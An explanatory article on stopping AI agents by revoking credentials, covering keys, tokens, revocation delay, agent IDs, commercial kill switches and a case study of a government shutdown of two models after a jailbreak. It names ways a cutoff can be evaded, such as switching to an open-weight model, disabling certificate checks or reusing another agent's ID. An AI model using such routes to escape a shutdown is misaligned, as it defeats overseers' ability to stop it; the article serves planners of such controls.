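# Revoking credentials to stop AI agents: reliability, outages and staged cutoff

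## How AI agents get access, and what revocation takes away

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools and online services, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. An agent can place an order, edit a record or move money only if the service involved accepts its *credential*, a digital proof, such as a key, token or certificate, that the request is allowed. *Revocation* means declaring a credential invalid before it expires. Companies routinely revoke the credentials of departing employees and hacked accounts, and several proposals would use revocation to stop dangerous AI agents. Anyone planning or evaluating such a cutoff has to work out whether it would stop the agent and what else it would stop.

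Services make two separate checks on a request. *Authentication* establishes who is asking. *Authorization* determines whether that party may take this action, for this person or company, at this moment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent as another client program that has to pass both checks. An agent may use several credentials in a day, from different issuers and with very different lifetimes.

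### A purchasing assistant's working day

A manufacturing company's purchasing assistant, for example, is an ordinary program that runs on the company's own server and relies on a language model to decide what to do next. It collects the workshop's requests for parts and sends them to a hosted model, which runs on the model provider's machines and is available to customers over the internet. Each time the program calls the model, it sends an *API key*, a long secret string that identifies a customer or program to a service and usually works until someone withdraws it. The model provider issued the key and checks it at an *enforcement point*, the place where a service checks a credential and allows or refuses the request. The key works for anyone who has a copy, so OpenAI warns customers that a leaked key lets strangers use the service through the customer's account.

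The customer decides how long the key lasts. Anthropic's *Authentication*, its documentation for Claude developers, lists choices from three hours to "Never", and nobody can change the choice after the key is created. A key can act as a particular employee or as a service account, a named identity for software, with no password or email address. An older type of key acts as neither and keeps working after the employee who created it leaves. Organisations can set a maximum lifetime, but this may do little about keys already in use. Under the *API key expiration policy* of Mistral, another model provider, a new limit applies only to new keys.

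Some providers now offer short-lived credentials as a replacement for static keys. Anthropic made them generally available in June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*). The program presents a signed token from a system its own company already trusts, and Anthropic gives it a temporary token in exchange. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the customer can set the temporary token's lifetime to between 60 seconds and 24 hours, with a default of one hour. The temporary token also lasts at most twice the time left on the signed token, though never less than 60 seconds. If the signed token has ten minutes left and the customer has set a lifetime of one hour, the temporary token lasts twenty minutes.

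At half past eight the assistant needs the company's stock records, so it signs in through the company's *identity provider*, the service that checks who a person or program is and issues tokens that other services accept. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), based on hands-on testing, describes the special arrangement for agents in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider. The secret or certificate is held by a parent template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, and not by the agent's own identity. The agent's access depends on the blueprint signing in with that credential and obtaining an exchange token for that particular agent.

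At the end of the exchange the assistant has an *access token*, a credential that lasts for a limited time and covers a limited set of actions. The *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard behind most such tokens, defines it as "a string representing an access authorization issued to the client". Entra's access tokens last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's instructions for cutting off a user. The identity provider issued the token, but a different party, the stock database, has to decide whether to accept it.

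By ten the assistant is ready to order steel from a supplier, whose service belongs to another company and takes no instructions from the assistant's employer. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an IETF working draft, set out how the two companies' systems can cooperate, and list AI agents that use outside tools among the intended uses. It goes as follows:

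1. The assistant asks its own company's identity provider for permission to use the supplier's service on a buyer's behalf.
2. The identity provider checks the company's policy and signs a short-lived grant addressed to the supplier.
3. The assistant hands the grant to the supplier's authorization server, the machine that issues the supplier's tokens.
4. That server applies the supplier's own policy and issues the supplier's own access token.
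5. The supplier's ordering service checks that token on each request.

In the draft's worked examples, the grant lasts 300 seconds and the supplier's token lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day, though a supplier could choose a much shorter lifetime. If the company cuts the assistant off at its own identity provider at five past ten, the assistant can get no more grants. But the token it collected at ten would still work until ten the next morning, unless the supplier withdraws it. The ordering service has no direct trust relationship with the buyer's identity provider and doesn't need to check with it.

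Companies are already adopting this design. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced a stable version of it for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and named Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among the adopters. It gives a company one central place to decide which agents may connect to what. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that this central layer does not inspect an agent's traffic after the supplier has issued its token, so it does not check what the agent does once connected.

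Some suppliers ask for a *certificate* instead, a statement that binds a name to a cryptographic key and has a fixed expiry date. A certificate authority signs it, and the company may run its own authority. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* recommends that both sides of every call present a certificate and verify the other's, because a network address or a shared key proves little about which agent is calling.

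In the afternoon the assistant starts a *sub-agent* to compare freight quotes. A sub-agent acts on authority passed down from the agent that started it. The grants from the company to the buyer to the assistant to the sub-agent form a *delegation chain*. In a well-built chain each link can do less than the one above it, so the sub-agent might be able to read quotes but not accept them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields, so the service receiving a request can identify both. They found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a longer chain trace the authority back to the person who gave it. The draft by Parecki and colleagues has an optional field for the acting agent but leaves the rules for filling it in to later work.

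Many companies simply let a sub-agent use its parent's key. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. When agents share a key, nobody can tell which agent sent a given request, and nobody can cut off the sub-agent without also cutting off its parent. The usual proposed fix is to give each agent its own identity.

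### Three ways a credential stops working

The simplest way for a credential to stop working is *expiry*. Services stop accepting it at a time set in advance, without anyone having to make a decision that day. Every request made with an expired Anthropic key returns an error, and the owner cannot reactivate the key and must create a new one.

Someone has to decide to revoke a credential. On Anthropic's platform, a customer can permanently revoke a key by deleting it, though the key stays on a list as a record. If the key belongs to an employee or a service account, removing that identity has the same effect.

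*Suspension* is a reversible withdrawal of access that keeps the identity on record. Anthropic's customers can disable a key and later enable it again. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes the same option for whole agents. An administrator can disable an agent so that it receives no more tokens, while its identity and details remain available for an investigation. Suspension is useful when a fault is only suspected, because restoring service after a false alarm takes one click and no new keys.

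Revoking a credential the agent already holds has a different effect from cutting off the source of new ones. Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule* illustrates the difference. A federation rule is a setting that lets a company's programs exchange their own tokens for Anthropic's. When an administrator archives the rule, the exchange stops immediately, but Anthropic tokens the programs already hold remain valid until they expire, which could take most of an hour with the default lifetime.

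### How a service finds out

A service that receives a token can either query the issuer each time to check that the token is still valid, or rely on a stored answer until that answer expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised a way for a service to ask a token's issuer whether the token is active. The issuer checks, among other things, whether the token has been revoked. Checking on every request takes time and adds load to the issuer's servers, so the standard lets a service cache the reply for a while. Richer notes that if the issuer revokes a token during that time, the token will still work at any service relying on the old reply. Highly sensitive services can turn off caching and accept the extra traffic.

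A service can check many tokens without asking the issuer whether they are still valid. The issuer writes the permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it, so the service only has to verify the signature and check the expiry time. The tokens that Claude presents to a customer's own gateway work this way. According to Anthropic's token reference, nobody can revoke them before they expire, and no revocation list or status service exists for them. They last at most ten minutes, and that short lifetime is the only safeguard. Google Cloud's *Token types* says that some of its access tokens can be revoked and others stay valid until they expire. A service checking a certificate can either download a published list of revoked certificates and use it until the next edition, or ask about each certificate individually.

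The *revocation delay* is the time between the decision to revoke a credential and the last moment any enforcement point accepts it. Newer systems try to shorten this delay by notifying services of a change before tokens expire. Some Microsoft services can now do this for software identities as well as for people, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (September 2026).

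When a service checks a credential's status with the issuer and gets no answer, it can either allow the request, which is called *failing open*, or refuse it, which is called *failing closed*. A shop faces the same choice when its card terminal loses its connection to the bank. If the shop takes cards anyway and settles up later, sales continue, but stolen cards work too. Refusing every card until the connection returns stops the thief but also turns away honest customers who want to pay by card. Richer's standard favours refusal, since an issuer that cannot determine a token's state should reply that the token is not active. That rule doesn't cover cases where the issuer sends no reply at all. The outcome then depends on how the operator has set up each service, so anyone planning a cutoff has to check them individually.

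### What is left after the cut

Revocation removes an agent's permission to act through a service. It does not halt a running program, delete a model or undo what the agent has already done.

Suppose someone notices the assistant ordering forty times the steel the workshop needs and disables its identity at the identity provider. The program on the company's server keeps running. Microsoft says running agents "might begin to fail" after this step. Requests fail one after another as tokens expire, but meanwhile the program can retry, read files on its own disk and use any credential that came from somewhere else. Its supplier token may remain valid for hours. If it ordered through the supplier's website in a browser, it may also hold a login session created by that site, and Microsoft's instructions say Entra cannot directly revoke a session issued by another application. Disabling the identity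 also doesn't cancel the steel order, so someone has to call the supplier to do that.

Deleting the model provider's key comes closer to halting the agent, because the program can no longer use that model to choose its next step. But the program can still carry out steps already in its queue, and it may have a second model to fall back on. The first model keeps serving the provider's other customers. To end the program, someone has to stop it on the machine where it runs, and do the same for the sub-agent if that is running elsewhere. Withdrawing access has no effect on an agent running on a laptop with no network connection, which cannot order steel but keeps whatever data it has stored.

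Revoking a credential can also have unwanted effects. If the assistant shares its model key with the program that answers customers' emails, deleting the key stops both from using the model. Microsoft warns that some of its products expect agent identities to be available, and that without them these products may fail or fall back to ordinary software identities that lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. With such a fallback, the agent may keep running while the company sees less of what it does.

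How much else stops depends a good deal on how many identities the cut covers at once. A *total cutoff* withdraws all access from every agent, user or customer in a group at once. A *staged cutoff* withdraws access in ordered steps, by permission or by group, with a check between steps. For the purchasing assistant, the first step might remove its permission to place orders but still let it read the stock records while someone investigates the large steel order.

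## Choosing which credential to cut

The purchasing assistant depends on credentials controlled by the manufacturer, the model provider, the steel supplier and a certificate authority. Each withdrawal would stop different work and inconvenience different people. The table compares five possible cuts for an agent of this kind.

| What someone cuts | Who can do it | What stops | What keeps running | Who else loses service |
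|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's account or API key at the model provider | The provider, or the customer's administrator | The agent's calls to that provider's models | The agent's program, steps already in its queue, any other model it can reach | Other programs on the same key; if the whole account goes, everyone at the customer |
| The agent's tokens at the services it uses | Each service, and sometimes the company running the agent | The agent's requests to that service | Its model, and its access everywhere else | Usually nobody, if only this agent uses the token |
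| A certificate or registered identity belonging to the agent | Whoever issued or registered it | Requests to services that insist on a valid identity | Requests to services that don't check | People who rely on the agent's legitimate work |
| The account of the person or company it acts for | The employer, or the service that holds the account | Whatever the agent does through that account | Anything it does with credentials of its own | The account holder, and everyone who shares a company account |
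| The certificate of the model provider's own servers | The certificate authority that issued it | Connections from software that checks the certificate | The models themselves, and software that skips the check | Potentially all the provider's customers |

Revoking one credential does not stop an agent that holds other valid ones. A planner therefore has to start from the harm and work out which credential the agent is using to cause it and who can revoke that credential.

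### Cutting the agent off from its model

Withdrawing the customer's key at the model provider affects the agent's work at every service at once, and nobody has to identify those services first. The provider can do it without the customer's agreement. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require AI companies to keep an ability of this kind.

Revoking more of an account's access disrupts more programs and people besides the agent. Deleting a key that only the purchasing assistant uses stops just that assistant. Closing the manufacturer's account stops every program in the company that uses the provider's models. If the manufacturer has built a customer chatbot on those models, its customers lose access to that too.

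The provider may also see only part of what the agent does. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that users can combine the outputs of two hosted sessions with their own software, and the company hosting the sessions would not detect it. An agent can also start sub-agents at several providers. In one of their scenarios, an agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents that may run at different companies. If one provider closed the scammer's account, any sub-agents running elsewhere would keep making calls.

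### Models that run on the user's own machines

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Suppose the manufacturer stops paying for a hosted model and installs an open-weight one on its own server. The assistant's program now sends each prompt to another program on the same machine. Nobody outside the company issues or checks a key for this, so no model provider has a key to revoke. The developer that published the weights can't recall the manufacturer's copy. Deleting the manufacturer's old account or revoking the certificate of a provider's servers would not affect the assistant.

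Revoking access to a hosted model leaves a large gap, because the agent can run on an open-weight model instead. On common benchmarks, the best open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones by an estimated three to twelve months, depending on the skill. Someone who expects a cutoff can keep an open-weight model in reserve and switch to it when the hosted one stops responding.

If the agent runs on a rented server, the cloud company can stop it by closing the customer's account and turning off the machine. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider having auditors verify that cloud companies run only agents that have passed certain safety standards. They warn that such certification could be ineffective if many users modify and run their own agents. When the user owns the machine, outsiders can cut the agent's access only at the services it contacts.

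### Cutting the agent off from a service

The steel supplier can revoke the assistant's token for its ordering system on its own authority, usually without harming anyone else. The assistant can then place no more orders there, but it can still read the stock records, call its model and order steel from another supplier.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects media and shopping recommendations from many websites. It malfunctions, spams discussion forums and overloads services. Each service can revoke the agent's token and perhaps block its network address, but neither step keeps the agent off services it hasn't used before. Those services also have no easy way to recognise the agent, because each service issues its own tokens.

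Sometimes an agent has no token of its own to revoke. South warns that when agents operate a browser or desktop directly, they bypass the controls that services build into their APIs, the interfaces meant for other programs. If the assistant orders steel by logging in to the supplier's website as Maria, one of the company's buyers, the supplier sees only Maria placing an order. The supplier can then stop the assistant only by suspending Maria's account, which stops her from ordering too. If the whole purchasing department shares one login, the suspension locks out everyone in the department.

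Maria's employer can go further and disable her company account, which also cuts off her email and any agents she runs that are working properly. This is harsh, but it may be the right choice when nobody can tell her actions from the agent's. If the assistant had a token that identified it separately from Maria, as South recommends, the supplier could refuse the assistant and keep serving her.

### Cutting off the provider's servers

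The certificate on a model provider's servers lets customers' software confirm it has reached the real provider and set up an encrypted connection. Browsers make the same check on websites and warn users when a site fails it. If a certificate authority revoked the provider's certificate, customers' software that checks for revocation would refuse to connect.

Revoking the provider's certificate is a poor way to stop an agent. The certificate identifies the provider's servers, so revoking it can't single out one customer, let alone one agent. Each customer's own software checks whether the certificate has been revoked. That software includes the dangerous agent's program, and a programmer can turn the check off. Customers with careful security settings would lose service while a reckless one carried on. The provider could also seek a replacement from another authority, and some authorities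 issue certificates automatically. The models would keep running inside the provider's data centres, along with any agents that work there and don't need the public connection.

### Giving the agent an identity that someone can withdraw

A certificate or registered identity of the agent's own would allow a more selective cut. If many services recognised the same identity, withdrawing it could cut the agent off from all of them without affecting Maria's account or the model provider's other customers. Companies can already issue such identities for use on their own systems. Several proposals would extend them to the wider internet, but they differ in what someone would withdraw.

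Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose attaching an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID holds a unique identifier and other information, such as documentation about the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any instances it created or that created it. If a recommendation agent malfunctions, for example, services block it and use the ID to notify the *deployer*, the company that runs the AI system for the user. After several reports about the same ID, the deployer investigates and may shut the agent down. The ID lets separate companies establish that they are dealing with the same agent. The authors concede that a deployer might not respond, and an agent that someone runs at home has no deployer to notify.

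A service also has to verify that an ID is genuine and belongs to the agent using it. Attackers might alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections already prevent alteration, and digital signatures make forgery hard. The third attack matters most for a cutoff, because a banned agent could keep operating under the ID of an agent that isn't banned. To counter it, Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from standards that bind information about origin to a piece of content. The second agent's owner might even lend the ID, although the authors think the risk of lasting damage to its reputation may deter owners. An owner could also use the permitted agent to buy something for the banned one, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor, and the authors consider that hard to track or prevent.

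Users can also get around a block more simply, by copying the blocked session's inputs into a new session, which receives a new ID with no link to the old one. A deployer could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but the authors consider this more invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high. Banning the user would close this loophole, but that would also cut off all of that person's other agents.

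*Infrastructure for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's ID from the identity binding and certification that may come with it. *Identity binding* links the agent to a legal person or company. *Certification* attaches claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval.

Revoking a certificate of this sort withdraws a claim, and each service then decides whether that matters for its own dealings with the agent. For example, if the purchasing assistant's certificate states that a person reviews every large payment and the reviewer resigns, the issuer should revoke the certificate even though the assistant has done nothing wrong. A bank might then refuse the assistant's payments while a weather service continues to answer its queries.

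Chan and colleagues list the conditions for revocation as an open question. One difficulty is that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated the longer it operates. They also leave open who should make the claims, how a service can verify that a certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with, and what recourse should exist for mistakes in a certificate. Recourse is urgent for anyone planning a cutoff, because if an issuer revoked the assistant's certificate by mistake, the manufacturer could lose access to many services at once, and there is no agreed way to appeal.

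Chan, Wei and colleagues describe a company, TRUSTe, that claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. They cite evidence that sites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This gives some reason for caution about agent certificates, because an issuer that doesn't check an agent before certifying it is unlikely to notice when it should revoke the certificate.

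South also distinguishes between revoking an agent's credentials and removing its identity. When a company retires an agent or suspects that someone has compromised it, South recommends permanently deleting the identity and sending the deletion to every connected system, because an identity that outlasts its credentials could receive new ones. Companies already do this for departing employees with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and deleting accounts across many services. An experimental extension would cover agents.

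Permanently deleting an agent's identity conflicts with the need to investigate, whereas Microsoft's option to disable the agent keeps its details on record. It is probably sensible to disable the identity first and delete it once investigators have what they need. Deletion also takes effect only in connected systems that act on it, and a supplier outside the company's SCIM arrangements would never receive the instruction.

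Regulators and AI developers increasingly describe the aim as *traceable identity*. A service should be able to verify which agent it is dealing with, investigators should be able to trace actions to that agent afterwards, and someone should be able to intervene if it causes harm. The agent's credentials should cover a defined set of actions for a limited time, and the agent should be unable to pass them on. Some cloud platforms prevent transfer by binding a credential to the environment where the agent runs, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. Traceable identity is harder to achieve for agents that software creates, clones and destroys in quick succession, because an agent may finish its task and disappear before anyone revokes its identity.

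### A licence to operate

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes something closer to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. The certificate would cover a *deployment*, meaning a model together with its data, the actions open to it, its human oversight, its shutdown controls and its intended use. An assessment gives the deployment five scores from 0 to 100: risk (R), alignment with human goals and regulations (A), effects on third parties (E), control (C) and auditability (T). By default, the deployment passes only if every score reaches the threshold, written τ, for that use in that jurisdiction:

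R ≥ τ_R, A ≥ τ_A, E ≥ τ_E, C ≥ τ_C and T ≥ τ_T

If a regulator set every threshold at 70, a hospital system with four scores above 85 and a control score of 60 would fail, because a high average can't make up for an unreliable off switch. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also meet the threshold. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but the rule makes sense only if a high score means little risk, so the definitions need some repair.

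A deployment that passes receives a signed certificate with an expiry date. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in regulation. Revoking the certificate for one hospital's system would still allow the same model to operate elsewhere, which is far more selective than closing an account.

But revoking the certificate does not technically stop the system. The hospital still has to check the certificate and stop using the AI. Saparning expects regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators to check as well. Those checks could put pressure on a hospital that needs insurance, but much less on someone running an agent for fraud.

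### Will services refuse agents without a valid identity?

These proposals assume that the organisations an agent deals with will check its identity or licence and turn it away if that credential is missing or revoked. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them. By contrast, a company that has people review its agents' actions benefits immediately, even if no other company does the same.

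HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, is a hopeful precedent. It became the norm without central enforcement, after browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that software that inspects agents' IDs could exert similar pressure.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most people reach the web through a few browsers, so a warning in those browsers affects almost every site, but agents don't reach services through any comparable group of programs. More importantly, a browser can expect a certificate whenever it contacts a website, whereas the operator of a service often doesn't know that a client is an agent.

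A shop that wants to refuse unidentified agents must first tell them apart from its other visitors. Ordinary software has no IDs either, and Chan, Wei and colleagues think that extending an ID system to all software could be infeasible. CAPTCHAs, which websites use to distinguish people from programs, tend to be unreliable. Some agents do identify themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, cryptographically signs its web requests so that a site can verify where they came from. But an agent that uses a customer's browser and login can pass as that customer, so a strict rule would mostly block agents that disclose that they are agents.

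The shop could instead limit how many requests any visitor without an ID can make in a given time. Most people would never reach the limit, but it would slow down an agent sending spam. It would not have stopped the steel order, which was for forty times the right amount but took only one request.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues would require IDs only at services with a large effect on the world, such as those that move significant sums of money or contact people. They recommend limited experiments and worry about privacy and unfair exclusion. If a service followed this advice and admitted unidentified agents, an agent whose ID was revoked could discard it and return without one, perhaps at a slower rate.

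A service could get around the detection problem by giving agents a reason to identify themselves. For example, it could open a separate *agent channel* with a simpler interface and higher limits than its website for people. If a malicious prompt began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the channel while people kept using the website. Agents have less reason to use the channel as they get better at using ordinary web pages, so Chan and colleagues say that encouraging these channels could be time-sensitive.

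Revocation may achieve very little if only some services act on it, and which services do so matters more than how many. If eight of ten steel suppliers refuse to deal with the assistant because its certificate is invalid, it can place the whole order with one of the other two. But if every payment has to go through the manufacturer's bank, the bank alone can block payment to all ten.

Banks and telephone companies are better places to start than shops. Chan and colleagues propose that governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an AI system makes a large transfer. A telephone company could also require one before connecting an agent's calls. An agent may not need a bank or telephone company to copy confidential files to a public forum, so these requirements might not stop it from doing that.

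Participating services also have to recognise one another's identities. South warns that each vendor could develop its own proprietary system. A supplier that accepts one vendor's identities might then never learn that another vendor had revoked an agent's identity.

People who run their own agents could lose access to services, or have to use a commercial deployer, if IDs are hard to obtain. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests Let's Encrypt, which automated the creation of HTTPS certificates, as a model. But if anyone can get an agent ID automatically, an owner whose agent's ID has just been revoked can get a new one. An issuer could prevent this by tying each ID to a verified person, but people would then have to give up some privacy to use an agent.

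The assumption is much safer inside a single company. The manufacturer can require its stock database, email and file storage to accept only identities from its own identity provider. South finds that existing standards work well in this setting but may fall short when agents cross company boundaries. For the company's own systems, the agent's identity is a good credential to cut first, unless the agent is working through an employee's login. Outside the company, the manufacturer should also contact the bank and suppliers directly.

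### What companies can buy today

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, released an "AI Kill Switch" on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its agent security product. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the working feature blocks an agent's access to its models through a *gateway*, a checkpoint for traffic between a company's programs and AI models. The gateway can be CrowdStrike's own or a connected one from another vendor. SiliconANGLE reported in September that CrowdStrike's gateway was still in pre-beta testing and would apply the customer's policy to every call.

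Blocking an agent at the gateway has a similar effect to deleting its key at the model provider, but the customer does it on its own side and the key can remain valid. The provider keeps running and doesn't have to do anything. CrowdStrike planned for the gateway to consider the user, agent and device behind a request, which might let a customer block one agent without affecting the others.

Subin (2026) reported for CNBC, in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, that a person has to decide to cut the agent off and later to restore it. The block leaves the agent's code in place and works only if the agent's model traffic passes through a connected gateway. If the agent calls an open-weight model on its own server, that traffic might never reach a gateway.

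CrowdStrike advertised more than its product could yet do. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes a press release in which CrowdStrike promises that a defender can cut off an agent's network access and "terminate it where it runs". EconoTimes reports that termination on the agent's own machine was still to come, with no release date. Controls over identities, cloud environments, business applications and browsers were also in development. In a blog post about the launch, CrowdStrike (2026) describes control over model access as a foundation for wider containment.

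A customer relying on the November release would therefore still have to withdraw the purchasing assistant's supplier token and disable its identity by other means. Somebody would also have to notice the problem first, because an agent can misbehave while all its credentials are valid. The Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, whom Slashdot quotes from CSO Online, says a kill switch's effectiveness depends partly on how quickly someone detects abnormal behaviour, and that the switch can stop an agent but can't undo what it has already done.

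## Giving agents separate identities so that one can be cut off

A gateway or a supplier can block one agent only if it can distinguish that agent's requests from everyone else's. If a company runs 1,000 agents on one API key, revoking the key stops all 1,000, even if an investigator can tell from the orders which agent is buying far too much steel.

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents does 20 tasks a day, and together they use three versions of a provider's model. The company and the provider could divide them up in four ways.

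| One identity for each | How many | What a single cut stops | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 1 | All 1,000 agents, and any staff on the same account | Little extra, because the provider already keeps an account for billing |
| Model version | 3 | Every agent on that version, including other customers' agents if the provider makes the cut | An accurate record of which version each agent uses |
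| Agent | 1,000 | One agent | Someone to register each agent, name its owner and delete it when it retires |
| Task | 20,000 a day | One task | Software that issues credentials all day without human help |

A computer can easily issue 20,000 credentials a day, or about one every four seconds. The manual work takes much longer. If an employee needs ten minutes to register an agent and record who is responsible for it, registering 1,000 agents takes 167 hours, and the records start going out of date as soon as staff change jobs.

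Giving an agent a separate identity for each task is useful when a problem affects one task but the agent itself is sound. If a supplier's email contains hidden instructions that hijack one order, the company can revoke the credential for that order while the purchasing assistant continues with the rest. Revoking that credential achieves little if the assistant itself is faulty, because it will get a new one for its next task. Task credentials also make every agent depend on the service that issues them, so an outage there soon stops all the work.

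One token can carry several of these labels, so a company can use more than one row of the table. It has to choose the labels before an emergency, because a service can't sort requests by information that nobody recorded.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had this problem in June 2026, when the US government told it to withdraw two models from one group of people and the company couldn't tell who belonged to the group.

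On 9 June the company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only invited organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

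*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives the two sides' differing accounts of Friday 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The written directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

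The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a government licence, wherever they were, including in Anthropic's own offices. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people didn't have to state their nationality when they signed up. Location is a poor substitute, because a commercial VPN can disguise it and even an accurate location doesn't reveal citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for every customer. It could still block access to individual models, so all its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

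In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the order as a precaution against military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Reuters. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so by its own account a way around the safeguards was serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated, and that the shutdown would not have happened if the company had moved to fix it or pause access.

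In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. After further tests, it reported that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic also argued that probably no provider can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. Export control experts questioned whether the Commerce Department had the legal authority.

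The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show what a better jailbreak might have gotten from the same model. The directive, however, gave Anthropic no specific technical finding to answer. It also covered citizens of US allies, although Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, according to Axios.

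Access came back in steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

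Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models but kept the right to reimpose restrictions. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with access through the big cloud companies to follow as quickly as possible. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged, evidence-based return.

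Anthropic could begin restoring access to Mythos because the government let it sort users by organisation instead of nationality. The company still had no reliable way to check nationality, but it knew which organisations it had invited to use Mythos, about 200 firms according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Once the letter cleared whole organisations, including their foreign staff, a list of customers was enough. Anthropic had already been able to cut off a customer in this way. A source told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to end one telecommunications company's access, and that Anthropic did so quickly.

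Asking for nationality at sign-up would have only partly closed the gap, because many people reach a model through another company's software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, warns that they may also have to control access through internal tools and autonomous agents. If Maria, the buyer, isn't American, the assistant's requests on her behalf might count as hers, but the provider sees only the manufacturer's key. The manufacturer would have to check her status itself or send it to the provider with each request.

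Customers need to take some care even when sorting by model version. The same guide advises companies to check for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that still point to a suspended model. A program that automatically adopts the newest model may be using one that nobody at the company chose.

### Cutting one link in a delegation chain

Separate identities also let operators choose how many agents a cut affects when agents pass authority to one another. Suppose the purchasing assistant and the returns department's agent both use the same freight agent, which uses another agent to fill in customs forms. The manufacturer then withdraws the assistant's permission to use the freight agent. The simplest rule is to stop every agent further down the chain, which here means the freight and customs agents. The returns department then loses its freight quotes, although nobody withdrew its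 permission.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose cutting only the link. An agent then stops only if no other chain of valid permissions connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the company itself. Write G for the whole network of permissions, e for the withdrawn link, and reach(G) for all the agents that a valid chain connects to a starting point. The agents to stop are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

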